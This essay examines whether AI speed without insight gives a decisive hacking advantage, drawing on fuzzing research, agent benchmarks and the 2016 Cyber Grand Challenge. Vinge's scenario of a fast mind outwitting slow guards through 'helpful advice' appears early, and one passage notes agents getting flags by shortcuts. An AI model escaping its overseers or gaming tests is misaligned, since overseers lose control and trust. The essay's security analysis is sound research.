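# Does speed without deeper insight give an AI a decisive advantage in hacking?

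## What speed, insight and decisive advantage mean in hacking

Computer hacking here means getting a computer to do something its owner did not permit, such as handing over files, running a stranger's program or shutting down. For decades people did the thinking and used tools for the dull parts. AI systems built on language models, the software behind chatbots, now do a growing share of both. An operator can run such a system all night and start a thousand copies of it, which no human team can match. But a thousand copies of a poor hacker might get into a great many computers or none, depending on whether many quick attempts can make up for not understanding the target, and on how defenders use the same AI systems.

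### Fast minds and better minds

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge raised the general question of what speed can achieve without deeper insight at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used the name "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that simply runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be something more, though he found it hard to say what. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

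In the same passage, Vinge also argued that speed can be enough. He imagined a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and had little doubt that over years of subjective time the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. On this view, speed alone lets a human mind get past its guards, though it does little for a dog. Both claims can hold if the value of speed depends on the mind that gets it. Vinge added that a dog's mind might be another matter if it were cleverly rewired and then run fast.

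The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made a similar distinction in *Superintelligence*. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", while a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom also describes a collective superintelligence, a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system. Katja Grace's notes on that chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, explain that many minds are not quite the same as one fast mind because the work has to be split into parts and the parts have to communicate. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching together would be only a bit quicker than one.

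Speed here means the number of attempts or reasoning steps that a system and its copies complete per unit of time. Counting the copies makes sense because much of hacking can be split into parts. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise treats faster sequential computation and more parallel computation as two ways to speed up an AI's thinking, and notes that operators can copy a system together with everything it has learned. Insight is how likely each attempt is to succeed because the system understands the target. Speed can be turned into insight, as when a system spends a night reading a program's code before its first attempt. Grace makes the more general point in her notes that each of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence could eventually produce the others.

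### Flaws, fixes and the course of an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has configured it, that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working way of using that flaw to gain something the owner did not permit. Finding a vulnerability and developing an exploit for it are separate tasks, and many vulnerabilities never get an exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it, so they have had zero days to do so. After disclosure it becomes a known vulnerability, and the software's maker usually issues a patch, a corrected piece of the program. The patch gap is the time between a patch's release and its installation. Many users install patches late, which gives attackers time to use flaws that somebody else discovered.

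An attack on an organisation usually has several stages. The attackers find out what systems the target runs, get into one, gain wider permissions there, and move on to other machines in the same network. They keep a way back in and eventually carry out their aim, which may be to copy data, lock it for ransom or break something. Exploits can help at several of these stages, but a stolen password or a deceived employee often works just as well.

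### What more tries can buy

Suppose each try at a target succeeds with probability p, and no try affects any other. One try fails with probability 1 − p, so k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k tries is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^k

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on solving more problems with a language model on a fixed budget, uses this expression for repeated attempts at a single problem. Speed raises k and insight raises p.

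If p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 1%, a hundred tries give about a 63% chance of success. If p is one in a million, an even chance takes about 693,000 tries. At one try an hour, a single hacker would need 79 years, and a thousand copies of a program working at the same pace would need 29 days. While p is small, the overall chance of success depends almost entirely on p multiplied by the number of tries, k, so a system that is a thousand times faster can do about as well in the same time even if each try is a thousand times less likely to succeed. This is the best argument for speed, and it is correct within its assumptions, but it leaves out the cost. At a dollar a try, an even chance costs $69 when p is 1% and $693,000 when p is one in a million.

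The argument fails when p is zero, because (1 − p)^k then equals 1 for every k and the system never succeeds, however fast it runs, like Vinge's dog. This happens when the target has no such flaw, or when the flaw exists but the system never produces the kind of idea that would reveal it. It is hard to tell from the outside whether p is zero or just tiny, because a million independent failures in a row show only that p is probably below about three in a million.

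The value of p also varies between targets. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) worked out the consequences in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. On any one problem, the chance of still having failed shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. Averaged over a whole set of problems, it often shrinks far more slowly, as a power law, with the share still unsolved after k tries falling roughly like k^−b. They proved that this happens exactly when the set contains enough very hard problems, meaning that the density of success rates near zero follows a power law with exponent b − 1. If b were 0.3, ten times as many tries would only halve the share of problems still unsolved. Early results from a fast system can therefore mislead, because it tends to break into the easy targets first and then progress more and more slowly through the rest.

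*MOOSE-Star* (2026), a paper on training models to make scientific discoveries, describes the same long tail of cases that stay unsolved even with large sampling budgets. It adds a retrieval step that narrows the search before the model composes an answer, which can make each attempt much less likely to fail. In the terms above, this can improve p when increasing k no longer helps.

AI performance in hacking tests is similarly uneven. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant proves success by retrieving a hidden string, the "flag", from a vulnerable system. Agents did best on common types of challenge and worst where they had to discover something nonstandard or adapt over a long stretch. The best agent completed 35% of the intermediate checkpoints on average, but that figure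 is dated because stronger models have come out since April 2026.

The assumption that attempts are independent is even weaker. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports on agents that had three chances to submit a flag for each challenge. Of 90 successes, 83 came on the first submission. After a wrong answer, the agents tended either to abandon their approach or to repeat the same faulty process. A retry that repeats the same mistake adds little. This evidence is limited because the agents were mid-2025 models resubmitting within one run, and fresh runs may vary more. But copies of one model share its blind spots, so for some purposes a thousand copies may amount to far fewer than a thousand hackers.

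### Why hacking suits search, and where it stops

Trying many things is useful only if someone can tell which of them worked. A million drafts of a legal argument or a foreign policy would still need someone to judge them. In much of hacking, checking a result takes almost no effort. If an input crashes a program, the program has a bug, and in a capture-the-flag contest, a matching flag shows that the contestant has solved the challenge.

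In January 2026, the security researcher Sean Heelan argued in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that computing effort can replace hackers wherever two conditions hold. The agent must be able to search by itself, with an environment to work in, suitable tools and enough basic competence to move the search forward. It must also be able to verify its solution accurately, quickly and without human involvement. Heelan considers writing exploits the ideal case, because an exploit is meant to do something forbidden, and one can run it to see whether it does. Schneier (2021), in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, had made a similar point about hacking in a wider sense that includes tax codes and financial rules. He argued that an AI needs formal rules, a stated goal and feedback, and that the ambiguity of most human systems gives them some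 protection in the near term.

A checker's accuracy matters more when each try is less likely to succeed. In the one-in-a-million case, if the checker wrongly reports success 1% of the time, the 693,000 tries that give an even chance of a real success would also produce about 6,900 false ones. Volunteer programmers had a similar problem in 2025. According to *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, an essay of April 2026, people were asking chatbots to read code and write up its flaws, and most of the resulting reports described nothing anyone could reproduce. These reports flooded the programmes that pay for bug reports. Agents that could run the software and learn from what happened did much better.

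A check that correctly confirms a flag can also mislead an observer about the agent's insight. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that an agent may find a flag left exposed, recall or look up a published solution, or just guess. How the agent got the flag wouldn't matter to a thief, but it should matter to anyone using contest scores to judge how well a system understands its targets.

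Being able to check intermediate steps helps even more. If an attack has ten steps, each with a one-in-two chance of success, an attacker who learns only at the end whether the whole chain worked needs 1,024 full attempts on average. An attacker who can test each step and retry it before going on needs about 20 single tries. Search can therefore find long attacks when the attacker can save progress and try again, which is easy on a copy of the software in the attacker's own laboratory but often impossible in somebody else's network.

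Heelan emphasizes that difference. On a live target, some mistakes end the search for good because defenders notice the intruder and throw them out. Getting in, moving between machines, staying there and taking data all carry this risk, and Heelan grants that experiments with exploit writing reveal less about them. If each try has a 1% probability p of success, and each failed try has a 10% chance of ending the operation, the chance of ever succeeding is about 9%, however fast the tries come. Raising p to 10% lifts it to 53%. Speed still helps an attacker who can finish before anyone reacts, for example overnight, when nobody will read the alarm until morning.

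Limits on attempts work in the same way, at least for a single target. If a bank card locks after three wrong four-digit codes, a guesser has three chances in ten thousand of finding the right one. Someone with ten thousand such cards could expect to unlock three of them. An attacker who does not care which target they break into can therefore make up for the limit by trying many targets.

Long chains of steps cause a different kind of failure. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) sorted hacking agents' failures by whether better tools fixed them. Better tools fixed 68% of failures on tasks of one to three steps. On a practice network that required five to ten steps across several machines, 79% of failures remained, because the agents searched badly or lost track of what they had done. Agents with larger budgets have since got further on such networks,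 but if an agent loses track of its work, running it faster mostly makes that happen sooner.

### When a lead is decisive

Bostrom calls a lead a "decisive strategic advantage" if it is big enough for "complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry observes that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. Hacking alone would probably not be enough for that. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) considers an AI cyberweapon that could suddenly and comprehensively wreck a state's critical infrastructure, but places it below a "strategic monopoly" on power because the victim would keep its nuclear deterrent.

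Two ideas from this literature also apply at the smaller scale. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls advantage "necessarily relative", so an AI that breaks into more systems than last year's AI has gained no advantage if defenders have improved by as much. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) redefines Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. Takahashi doubts that being somewhat faster is enough to achieve this. He argues that many problems grow so fast in difficulty that extra computing power yields only logarithmic gains, so a sure lead would require overwhelming superiority. However, he allows that a temporary lead can become permanent if its holder uses it to pull further ahead before the others catch up.

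An attacker has a decisive offensive advantage in hacking if defenders cannot offset the attacker's lead in time, even with the same automation. Timing matters because even a perfect patch cannot prevent a break-in that happened a week before a hospital installed it. The definition gives both sides the same automation because an AI's success against unaided defenders may only mean that they need a similar AI. A single successful intrusion, however bad, does not meet the definition.

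Schneier expected defenders to come out ahead in the long run, because they can use AI to find and repair flaws before releasing software. He saw the danger in the transition, while old systems full of undiscovered flaws were still in use. Four years later, Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, were more worried. They wrote that the balance had long favoured attackers and that AI threatened to tip it completely, partly because people could no longer count on having time to patch. They also sketched a future in which networks find and repair their own flaws. The two essays are compatible, and the hopeful version differs from the alarming one mostly in how long the transition lasts.

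Their essay also says that AI agents need to excel in only one of four dimensions (speed, scale, scope or sophistication) to be useful. Schneier and Sanders (2025) explain these terms in *Where AI Provides Value*. Speed is doing a task faster than people can. Scale is doing it in millions of places at once, as advertising systems do. Scope is doing more kinds of task than any one person could, even if a specialist would do each of them better. Sophistication is taking more factors into account, as chess computers do. Speed raises k against one target, and scale raises it across many. Scope makes p greater than zero on more kinds of system, and sophistication comes closest to insight. A given amount of computing power usually forces a choice between scale and sophistication.

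In a comment on the 2025 hacking essay, a reader named Clive Robinson objected that "sophistication" was the wrong word for doing known things faster. He compared it to teaching old dogs' tricks to a pack of fast young dogs. This resembles Vinge's dog, but with a pack instead of a single animal. We can only tell whether the description fits by looking at actual cases.

Three questions help with any such case. Did speed let the AI find new things, or the same things sooner? Would a system with less insight into the target have needed more tries, or would it never have succeeded? Could the defenders have used the same tool early enough for it to matter?

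## Fuzzing on thousands of machines

Fuzzing means testing a program with very many automatically generated inputs to see which of them make it fail. A basic fuzzer, the tool that does this, contains almost no information about its target and compensates by running many tests, often thousands a second. No other public technique comes as close to speed without insight. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) traces fuzzing to a 1990 proposal by Miller and colleagues, so researchers have had plenty of time to measure what so much testing achieves.

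### How a fuzzer works

*Fuzzing with Agents?* (Vikram and Padhye, 2026) describes the loop that most modern fuzzers run. The fuzzer keeps a pool of saved inputs, such as a few small pictures for a program that opens pictures. It picks one, changes it at random by flipping bits or inserting and deleting chunks of data, and runs the program on the result. Extra code inside the program records which branches the run took, where a branch is one of the paths the program can follow at a decision point. If the new input reached a branch that no saved input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool. Otherwise, it discards the input. The fuzzer also checks every run for crashes. Testers usually add checks called sanitizers, which stop the program as soon as it misuses memory, because many such errors would otherwise go unnoticed.

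Saving the inputs that reach new code can greatly reduce the number of guesses a fuzzer needs. Suppose a program continues reading a file only if it begins with four particular bytes. A blind guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching all four. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte reaches new code and the fuzzer saves that input, so the search needs only about 1,024 guesses at the right positions. If the program compares all four bytes at once, the fuzzer has no partial progress to save, and each guess again has about a one in 4.3 billion chance.

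Symbolic execution gets past that kind of check by reasoning, which is a narrow form of insight. *Fuzzing: Challenges and Reflections* (Böhme, Cadar and Roychoudhury, 2020) describes symbolic execution as a way to systematically enumerate a program's interesting paths. The tool treats the input as a set of unknowns, collects the conditions that a path places on them, and passes these to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying all the conditions at once. The four-byte check then takes one query.

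But the reasoning is slow, and there may be far too many paths to check. Thirty yes-or-no decisions in a row allow more than a billion. *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) cites an earlier analysis that found even the most effective technique does worse than random testing if it spends too long on each input.

For some targets, a person has to do part of the thinking before fuzzing starts. A library is a collection of functions for other programs to use, so a fuzzer can't run it directly on a file. Someone has to write a harness, a small program that turns the fuzzer's bytes into calls to the library's functions. The choice and order of those calls determine which parts of the library the fuzzer can reach.

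### Google's fleet

Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, in December 2016. Five months later, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day. It had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities. A hundred days at that rate would mean about a trillion inputs for every bug, far more than a human tester could try.

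Large-scale fuzzing also found bugs in software that people had already searched. The engineers Alex Gaynor and Paul Kehrer added ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program, to OSS-Fuzz in December 2017, and its offshoot GraphicsMagick two months later. Others had fuzzed and audited both programs extensively, and one experienced tester thought that no trivial fuzzing bugs remained. According to Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick*, OSS-Fuzz began finding security issues in each within hours and eventually found more than 425.

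By 2020, Google was running its fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines. According to Böhme and Falk, the fuzzers had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects. The service had fuzzed 1,288 projects by January 2025, and *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts its total at more than 50,000 reported bugs as of 2026. In July 2026, Google began attaching AI-written patches to some of the reports. Its CodeMender agent looks for the cause of a crash and drafts a fix, which Google's engineers review for now before a maintainer sees it (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*).

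Fuzzing finds most of its bugs early. Shirai and colleagues studied 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions from 878 projects, where a session lasts around ten minutes by default. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects. The figure fell to 20% for the second session and under 5% by the twenty-sixth, then stayed around a median of 2.2%. Many of the bugs found later are probably new, because software changes while the fuzzing goes on, and an earlier study that they cite traced 77% of fuzzing bugs to recent changes in the code. Finding new bugs is useful to defenders, but it is little evidence of whether more fuzzing would have found the old ones.

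### What extra machines buy

Böhme and Falk tried to measure that directly. They fuzzed 294 programs: 263 from OSS-Fuzz, 25 from a Google test suite in which every program had a known vulnerability, and six other open-source programs. They ran a fuzzer called LibFuzzer on the first two groups for six hours at a time, and another, AFL, on the last group for days. Counting repetitions, this took over four years of processor time. More than half of that went to libxml2, a library for reading XML files, which they fuzzed ten times for 90 days each time.

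Böhme and Falk did not have thousands of machines, so they simulated them by dividing every recorded time by the number of machines. If one machine finds a bug after six hours, eight machines together produce inputs eight times as fast and should find it after 45 minutes. This method assumes that the machines share each discovery instantly and without any overhead, which makes large fleets look more effective than they would be.

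The study found two empirical laws. The first is that multiplying the number of machines by a given factor adds only a fixed number of new bugs found in the same time. If doubling the number of machines yields one more bug, finding ten more takes 1,024 times as many machines. For vulnerabilities in the Google test suite, a straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines explained over 97% of the variation. For three of the six programs fuzzed with AFL, the returns were even worse than logarithmic.

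The second law is that the time needed to find bugs the fuzzer would have found anyway falls in proportion to the number of machines. Exposing the same vulnerabilities in the test suite took 5 hours and 40 minutes on one machine and under a minute on 512.

The first law has better support than the second. The second is close to being an assumption of the method, because dividing all the times by 512 makes everything happen 512 times sooner. Real fleets do not get this speedup automatically. In a preliminary experiment with fuzzers running side by side, 32 that did not share their saved inputs scaled hardly better than 32 that used no coverage feedback at all. The first law is a real finding about programs, though the set-up limits it. Böhme and Falk left out programs that crashed or stopped yielding anything new within minutes. They also deleted the starting inputs that the OSS-Fuzz projects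 supplied, because discovery often stalled almost at once with those in place. They therefore measured progress from scratch, whereas a real defender or attacker would begin with years of accumulated inputs.

### Common bugs and rare bugs

The explanation lies in how unequal bugs are. If bug i has a probability pᵢ of turning up on any one random input, the expected number of bugs found after n inputs is the sum over all bugs of the formula for repeated tries:

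S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Each term stays near zero until n approaches 1/pᵢ and then climbs quickly towards one. A fuzzer that has run a billion inputs has therefore found most of the bugs that are more common than one in a billion, and few of the rarer ones. Suppose every tenfold range of odds contains the same number of bugs, so that there are as many between one in a million and one in ten million as between one in ten million and one in a hundred million. Then every tenfold increase in inputs finds the same number of new bugs, which is the first law. This distribution is the extreme case of the long tail that Schaeffer and colleagues described for language models, with their exponent b close to zero.

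Böhme and Falk simulated this with 1,000 imaginary bugs and got nearly a straight line. With a single bug, however, the chance of finding it roughly doubled each time the number of machines doubled, until discovery became likely. The law also fails if all bugs are equally hard to find. The law therefore depends on the mix of bugs in real software, and a bigger fleet could quickly break a target with one remaining flaw of moderate difficulty.

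Böhme and Falk's own data give a reason not to extend the line too far. In libxml2, code coverage grew slowly for a long time, rose suddenly, and then followed a second straight line. They do not say why, but a fuzzer would produce this pattern if it finally guessed an input that got past a barrier, because all the code behind the barrier would become reachable at once.

### A defender with 2.5 million machines

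To illustrate the laws, Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's fuzzers have run on 25,000 machines for a month without finding anything new. Google then switches to 2.5 million machines, a hundred times as many, finds five critical bugs in the next month and fixes them. They conclude that an attacker running the same fuzzer on 5 million machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding an unknown critical bug in a month, and that one with 250 million machines would find at most five.

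The answer for 250 million machines follows from the first law, since another hundredfold increase should bring another five bugs. The 15% figure does not seem to follow. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is log 2 / log 100, or about 0.15, of a hundredfold increase. At five bugs per hundredfold increase, the attacker with twice as many machines should expect 5 × 0.15 ≈ 0.75 bugs. If bugs turn up independently, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − e^(−0.75), or about 53%. The paper gives no derivation for its 15%, which would be about right for one bug per hundredfold increase. Böhme and Falk may have left out the factor of five, but this is a guess.

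The 53% estimate may be too low because it assumes the attacker continues from where Google stopped. An attacker who starts afresh will also find some bugs that Google could have found but missed by chance. With the same mix of common and rare bugs, the attacker could expect to find 5 × log 3 / log 100, or about 1.2, bugs that Google missed. An attacker with only as many machines as Google could still expect to find 0.75.

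An attacker can therefore still find some bugs when the defender matches its speed, and a single critical bug may be enough for an intrusion. The example is still evidence against speed as a source of lasting advantage, because an attacker who spends a hundred times as much as Google finds only about five more bugs, and a defender who finds those first can fix them. How much that matters depends on how many vulnerabilities the program has left. Speed helps far more when both sides are racing to find bugs within reach of either, since 512 machines can do an afternoon's work in a minute.

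### Bugs that years of fuzzing missed

All of this concerns bugs that the fuzzer has some chance of hitting. In 2021, Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, found a serious flaw in NSS, Mozilla's cryptography library. The library copied digital signatures into a fixed-size space without checking that they fit. The original code dated from 2003, and the mistake had been exploitable since 2012. Yet NSS was among the first projects in OSS-Fuzz, Mozilla also fuzzed it separately, and a commercial code checker had been monitoring it since 2008.

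Ormandy (2021) gives three reasons why the fuzzing missed the flaw. First, testers had fuzzed each component by itself, so one fuzzer built objects that could have triggered the flaw but discarded them without using them to check a signature. Second, testers had capped inputs at 10,000 bytes, although the library accepted larger ones. Third, the coverage figures were misleading because they combined the results of all the fuzzers. The faulty code appeared well tested, but the fuzzers that reached it used fixed certificates and could not have produced a relevant input.

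Those fuzzers had no chance of finding the flaw on any try, so more machines would not have helped. But the flaw was not deep. Ormandy found it with an experimental fuzzer and saw no reason why even rudimentary fuzzing could not have caught it earlier. OpenSSL, another cryptography library, later had a flaw that its developers at first rated critical. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda relays the observation that LibFuzzer could have found it in a second with the simplest suitable harness. In both cases, a little understanding of where to point the fuzzer would have helped more than any amount of extra computing.

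GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* adds the case of GStreamer, which opens media files on many Linux desktops. A GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024, after seven years of continuous fuzzing. GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, which together reached about 19% of its code, while OpenSSL had 139. The researcher also describes flaws that fuzzers miss because they test inputs so quickly. Fuzzers typically allow each run a few milliseconds, but one flaw in a PDF library took 12 hours to trigger. Another, in libxml2, needed an input of more than two gigabytes.

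Running the faulty code may not be enough to expose the bug either. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in the video library FFmpeg that had gone unnoticed for 16 years. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times. A line of code can work on nearly every run and fail only when the program is in a particular state. Coverage feedback registers only the first time a line runs, so nothing steers the fuzzer towards that state.

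### When AI improves the fuzzer

When Böhme and Falk's paper appeared, several security researchers objected that nobody has to keep using the same fuzzer. One of them, Cornelius Aschermann, pointed out that better mutations and feedback can cut the computing time needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. Such improvements took skilled people a lot of work at the time, but language models can now do much of it.

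In 2024, SC Media reported that harnesses written by a Google language model let fuzzers reach 370,000 more lines of code across 272 OSS-Fuzz projects. They exposed 26 bugs that, according to Google, the existing harnesses could not have found. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) later reported that over 78% of its AI-written harnesses increased coverage of their target function within an hour.

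FuzzAgent goes further and automates the whole job, from building the library to judging the crashes. Lyu and colleagues give an example from the compression library zlib. One harness called the main compression function but never the function that attaches an optional header, so no input could reach the code that handles headers. FuzzAgent traces such a gap to the missing call and writes a new harness that includes it, which gives the fuzzer a chance of reaching that code.

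Lyu and colleagues tested FuzzAgent on 20 libraries, where it covered 45% more branches than the existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses. Their comparison with three other AI systems is more relevant to speed, because those systems relied more on producing harnesses in bulk. On the 15 libraries that all four systems could handle, FuzzAgent reached 51% of branches with at most 31 harnesses per library, while ProteusFuzz reached 44% with up to 291. PromptFuzz added about 9 branches per attempt at writing a harness, against 330 for FuzzAgent. Making better attempts was much more effective than making more of them, although ProteusFuzz did outperform FuzzAgent on one library, curl.

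The difference was larger still when it came to actual bugs:

| System | Crashes recorded | Reported as library bugs | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProteusFuzz | 313,437 | 439 | 4 |
| FuzzAgent | 1,098 | 128 | 102 |

Most of the rivals' supposed bugs were mistakes in their own harnesses. A crash proves that something is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the fault is in the library or the harness, so someone has to work that out. This removes fuzzing's great strength, which is that its results are easy to check. For *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) approached the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about AI-written harnesses. The main worry among those who replied was false alarms.

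Sheng and colleagues had their AI system check harnesses as well as write them. It found 53 faults in 586 harnesses already in use at OSS-Fuzz, and maintainers confirmed 45 of them. Repairing the harnesses revealed two bugs that the faults had hidden, one of which had been in OpenSSL for over 25 years. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), which uses language models to pick out suspicious code for a fuzzer to test, reports another 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 OSS-Fuzz projects, 26 of them confirmed.

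Insight can even replace part of the fuzzing loop. Vikram and Padhye had an AI coding agent read the source code of seven Java libraries and write input generators, programs that produce random but meaningful test inputs. For a compiler, the generator produced whole programs in which one class inherits from another and redefines its methods, which random changes to a text file would almost never do. The AI-written generators covered more code than human-written ones on six of the seven libraries, though the difference was statistically significant on only four. Saving and mutating successful inputs helped the human-written generators significantly. The agent had already built most of what this step would discover into its own generators, so there it typically added less than 3%, which was not significant.

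So the objection is right that changing the fuzzer can make the next bug much easier to find, but the experiments do not show that diminishing returns go away. Once FuzzAgent had finished writing its harnesses, a further round of plain fuzzing with them added less than 3% to its coverage, while replacing its language model with a stronger one added 18%. We would expect this if each improvement reaches a new set of bugs and then runs into diminishing returns. Aisle's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that this is why fuzzing never found all of OpenSSL's bugs. Aisle sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in there always being more to find, but the OpenSSL bug that went unnoticed through 25 years of testing supports its argument.

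An ordinary fuzzer misses some flaws however good its inputs are. A program that shows one customer's records to another has a serious vulnerability, but it does not crash, so the fuzzer counts the run as a success. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) notes that even specialised fuzzers for JavaScript engines, the part of a browser that runs a web page's code, still struggle to find logic bugs like this. The paper uses AI agents to reason about the code directly.

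Years of fuzzing therefore protect a program mainly against attackers who fuzz it in the same way. Someone with a better harness finds new bugs, including easy ones, that billions of earlier tests could not have reached. The same harness is just as useful to the program's maintainers, and price is no longer much of an obstacle, since FuzzAgent's language model cost an average of $3.17 per library. The outcome then depends on who runs the better fuzzer first and how soon the fixes reach users.

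## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge and Mayhem's match against humans

In August 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a hacking contest between computers in Las Vegas. Each entrant was a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds flaws in other software, proves them with working exploits and repairs them, all without human help. The winner, Mayhem, played the next day against 14 of the world's best human teams at DEF CON, a large hackers' conference. The first contest had many fairly easy programs and the second had a few very hard ones, so together they are a rough test of where speed helps.

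### The all-machine tournament

More than 100 teams signed up. In the qualifying round, in June 2015, their systems had 24 hours to find and fix flaws in 131 small programs. The security company Trail of Bits rented 297 large cloud servers when 17 would have been enough, according to its report *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015). The company's system found the second-highest number of bugs but finished ninth, two places short of the final, because its repaired programs ran too slowly.

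DARPA gave each of the seven finalists 64 powerful servers and cut them off from the outside world. The programs ran on DECREE, a stripped-down operating system built for the contest. System calls are the requests a program can make to the operating system, such as opening a file. DECREE had only seven, compared with more than 300 in Linux, and it had no files. Many members of Team Shellphish, whose system Mechanical Phish came third, thought this simplification did more than anything else to make the contest possible (*Cyber Grand Shellphish*, 2017).

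The final lasted just over nine hours and 96 rounds, according to the official archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. DARPA released 82 programs over that time, usually with about 15 in play at once, and every team had to run its own copy of each. DARPA's *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament* explains that three numbers, multiplied together, determined the score. For each program in each round, a team earned:

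100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a repair broke the program or slowed it down. Security was 2 if no rival had exploited the team's copy in that round, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation scored attack and rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals the team exploited. A perfect round on one program was worth 400 points. A team that left the program alone got 200 if nobody broke into it and 100 if somebody did. Installing a repair took the program out of service for a round, so the team earned nothing on it that round.

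### How Mayhem worked

Mayhem came from ForAllSecure, a company founded by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which took over when the fuzzer got stuck at a check. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, reports that fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution 33%. But the fuzzer often succeeded only because symbolic execution had already reached a promising part of the code.

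All seven finalists used the same basic fuzzer, AFL, and the same amount of hardware, so differences in raw speed probably explain little of the ranking. The teams differed more in how their systems reasoned about programs, wrote exploits and decided what to repair.

People had worked out most of Mayhem's strategy in advance. Its team captain, Alex Rebert, told podcast host Vamosi in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* that Mayhem repaired a program only when there were signs that somebody could exploit it. It also sent rivals inputs that crashed their programs but did no further harm, so that they might waste a round on repairs. Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2017) observed in *How Shall We Play a Game?* that people still developed such strategies by hand, even with automated tools, and that this was a bottleneck in practice.

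### Winning while idle

Mayhem built up a lead and then stopped submitting exploits and repairs. It was still drawing a lot of power, so it was evidently still working on something. Its builders asked DARPA to let them restart it, but DARPA refused because the contest was supposed to be fully autonomous. The builders never established the cause. One of their theories was that data had arrived faster than Mayhem could process it, so it was working on rounds that were already over.

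fuzyll (2016), a hacker who analysed DARPA's scoring data, found that Mayhem did nothing for the last 30 or so rounds. It still won, with 270,042 points against 262,036 for the runner-up, Xandra. fuzyll then worked out the score of an imaginary system that did nothing from start to finish. It came to 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000.

The round-by-round scores also show that Mayhem gained its whole advantage over the imaginary idle system in the first third of the game. It was 11,701 points ahead after 30 rounds and finished 11,542 ahead. Xandra was still playing in the last 36 rounds, but only reduced Mayhem's lead over it from about 9,800 points to 8,000.

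Doing nothing scored so well because attacks rarely worked. fuzyll's totals imply that any system had a successful exploit in only 18% of cases, counting each program in each round as one case. In the other 82%, a repair could only lose points. Mechanical Phish repaired nearly everything, and its builders estimate that the downtime alone cost them around 17,000 points. They also had to withdraw 17 of their 78 repaired programs, because ten no longer worked properly and seven ran too slowly. Team Shellphish later simulated the alternatives:

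| Strategy | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Repair nearly everything (what Mechanical Phish did) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Attack but never repair | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Attack first, then repair the same program | 271,506 | 1st |
| Do nothing at all | 255,678 | 3rd |

Team Shellphish's estimate for a system that did nothing is slightly lower than fuzyll's but leads to the same conclusion. Both estimates could be too high. As fuzyll points out, a system may have found an exploit only after all its rivals had repaired the flaw. That exploit would be missing from the data, even though it would have worked against an idle system. Team Shellphish doubt that this happened often, because Mayhem had repaired only ten programs and so remained open to most attacks.

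The result shows that producing repairs quickly helps little, and can even do harm, if the defender can't tell which repairs are needed or whether they work. Defenders of real software should still act, though. Under the contest's rules, a flaw did no harm until a rival exploited it, and each program left the game after a while. Real software stays in use for years, so attackers can keep looking for flaws.

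### Against human teams

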